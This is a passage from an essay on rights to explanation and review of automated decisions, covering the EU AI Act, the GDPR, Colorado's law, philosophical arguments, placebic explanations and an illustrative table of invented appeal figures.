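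The quality of a review also matters, but the job seekers knew only that a human would look at the application again. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check, and a study in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. They also cite a study by Lyons and colleagues (2022) in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Colorado's ban on deferring to the system addresses the problem of deference, and a deadline would address the borrowers' concern about speed. Limiting the right to what is commercially reasonable could take away much of its value, because the appeal in the survey had no such limit.

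### When an explanation costs accuracy

Most members of the citizens' juries chose accuracy over explanation in medicine, but not in recruitment or criminal justice. If explanations make systems less accurate, a law requiring the same explanation everywhere would go against the jurors' informed choices in medicine.

The AI Act happens to follow a similar division. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation for uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and many uses in criminal justice. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role. The hospital would still receive information about the system under Article 13, once that article applies.

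An explanation need not reduce accuracy, though. A bank can keep its most accurate model and rerun a refused application with €2,000 less debt to see whether the decision changes. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough for CK.

An explanation can also leave out what the borrower would most object to. If either less debt or a different postcode would have changed the decision, a bank can truthfully mention only the debt and hide its use of her postcode. Many people object to certain inputs even when those inputs improve predictions, so a regulator, not the bank, should choose which inputs to test.

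### Who should receive the information

Decision subjects should be free to ignore an explanation. Someone whose loan application has failed may not want to read about her weaknesses, and nobody else suffers if she doesn't. But the explanation should not depend entirely on her asking for it. In Chan's second experiment, participants offered less for an explanation when new information had made it more useful, so people who need one may not realise it. Article 15 of the GDPR gives access on request. Colorado's law fits this evidence better, because it requires companies to send a short description to everyone who receives an unfavourable decision and to provide more on request.

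The argument for letting people choose whether to see an explanation is much weaker for staff who make decisions about other people. The loan officers in Chan's study were more likely to skip an explanation when their own bonus was at stake, and in a real bank any harm from that choice would fall on the borrower. Article 14 requires systems that people can interpret and override, but a bank could provide one even if its loan officers never opened an explanation.

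Making officers click on the explanation would probably achieve little, because most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command displayed to them. A bank could instead ask the officer to record which factor counted most against the applicant and whether it was a fair reason for refusal. It could also give a sample of explanations to a reviewer whose pay does not depend on lending. Both approaches would need a trial, since officers could learn to fill in the record as carelessly as they would click.

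Courts and regulators need more detail than a borrower could use, including trade secrets and test results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes such rules for AI in US government agencies. Each agency would keep a dossier on a system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Some updates to a model would count as changes to the rule it applies and require a new legal process. Courts would defer to an agency that had properly audited its system. Because one evaluation can support thousands of decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

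Caputo also warns that procedural duties can defeat their own purpose as they accumulate. The US government took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although the law requires a concise statement. Each requirement may have made the decision easier to review, but together they make government harder for the public to understand. A legislator who adds an explanation, an audit report and a notice to every automated decision could produce the same result, which is another reason to send each kind of information to the people who can use it.

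### Whether preferences should settle the matter

Two philosophers reach very different conclusions about explanation, and neither bases them on what people say they want. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to whoever makes decisions about them, and to further those interests within an institution. A job applicant who knows the hiring rules can prepare for them, and if she knows how the employer applied them to her, she can challenge a mistake. The applicant has this interest even if she never asks for an explanation, just as people who never go to court have an interest in being able to.

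Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine should put proven accuracy first. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about disease have sometimes led them to give harmful treatments. He therefore thinks testing a system carefully for a particular use matters more than being able to explain its results. His argument does not depend on patients agreeing, since a preference for explanations, like the one in the Danish survey, does not make a diagnosis more accurate.

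Each argument is strongest for a different kind of decision. London's standard works when people can find out whether the system was right. Later scans and symptoms usually show whether a patient had a stroke. But an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so nobody can fully verify a hiring system's accuracy. Self-advocacy is possible in hiring because an applicant can adapt to the rules or dispute them, but it can't change whether a patient has a blood clot.

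The division is not perfect. A patient may need reasons when she has to choose between treatments with different side effects, because the best choice depends partly on her values. A system proven accurate in one hospital may also be less accurate in another, so London's argument supports using an opaque system only where the evidence of its accuracy still holds.

Legislators still have reason to consult the people whom a law is meant to protect. If requiring explanations would delay those people's treatment or make it less accurate, they are the ones harmed, and legislators need a good reason to override their informed choice to do without explanations. The citizens' juries are better evidence of such a choice than an ordinary survey because the jurors deliberated for days. But the jurors who voted on the kidney case were not all kidney patients, and a majority of jurors cannot waive a right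 on behalf of the rest.

Wang and colleagues accept that people's preferences do not settle whether a law is adequate. Preferences are more useful for deciding how to provide a right, for example by finding out whether applicants would accept a slower decision in return for an appeal. They are least useful when people cannot observe the harm, such as a higher error rate for women across thousands of applications.

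### Explanations that only reassure

Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether an explanation requirement works, because an explanation can reassure people without telling them anything. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype that recommended meals. One group received real explanations, another "placebic" ones that conveyed no information, and a third none. People given the placebic explanations trusted the system about as much as those given real ones. A difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, but Henning and Langenbach found a related effect in a much larger sample: an automated letter seemed fairer to people if it merely mentioned "applicable regulations".

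A company that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to write an explanation that is soothing but uninformative. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" sounds fair, but it gave CK no way to understand her score.

A better test is whether an explanation helps the right people to object. Suppose a company rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a regulator has it send different letters to similar groups. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

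| Letter | Appeals from the 20 wrongly rejected | Appeals from the 80 rightly rejected | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Empty explanation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Informative explanation | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Compared with no explanation, the informative letter lets four times as many wrongly rejected applicants challenge the decision and halves the number of hopeless appeals. It also produces the most appeals overall. A regulator who judged the letters by how few people complained would choose the empty explanation, which leaves at least 19 of the 20 mistakes uncorrected.
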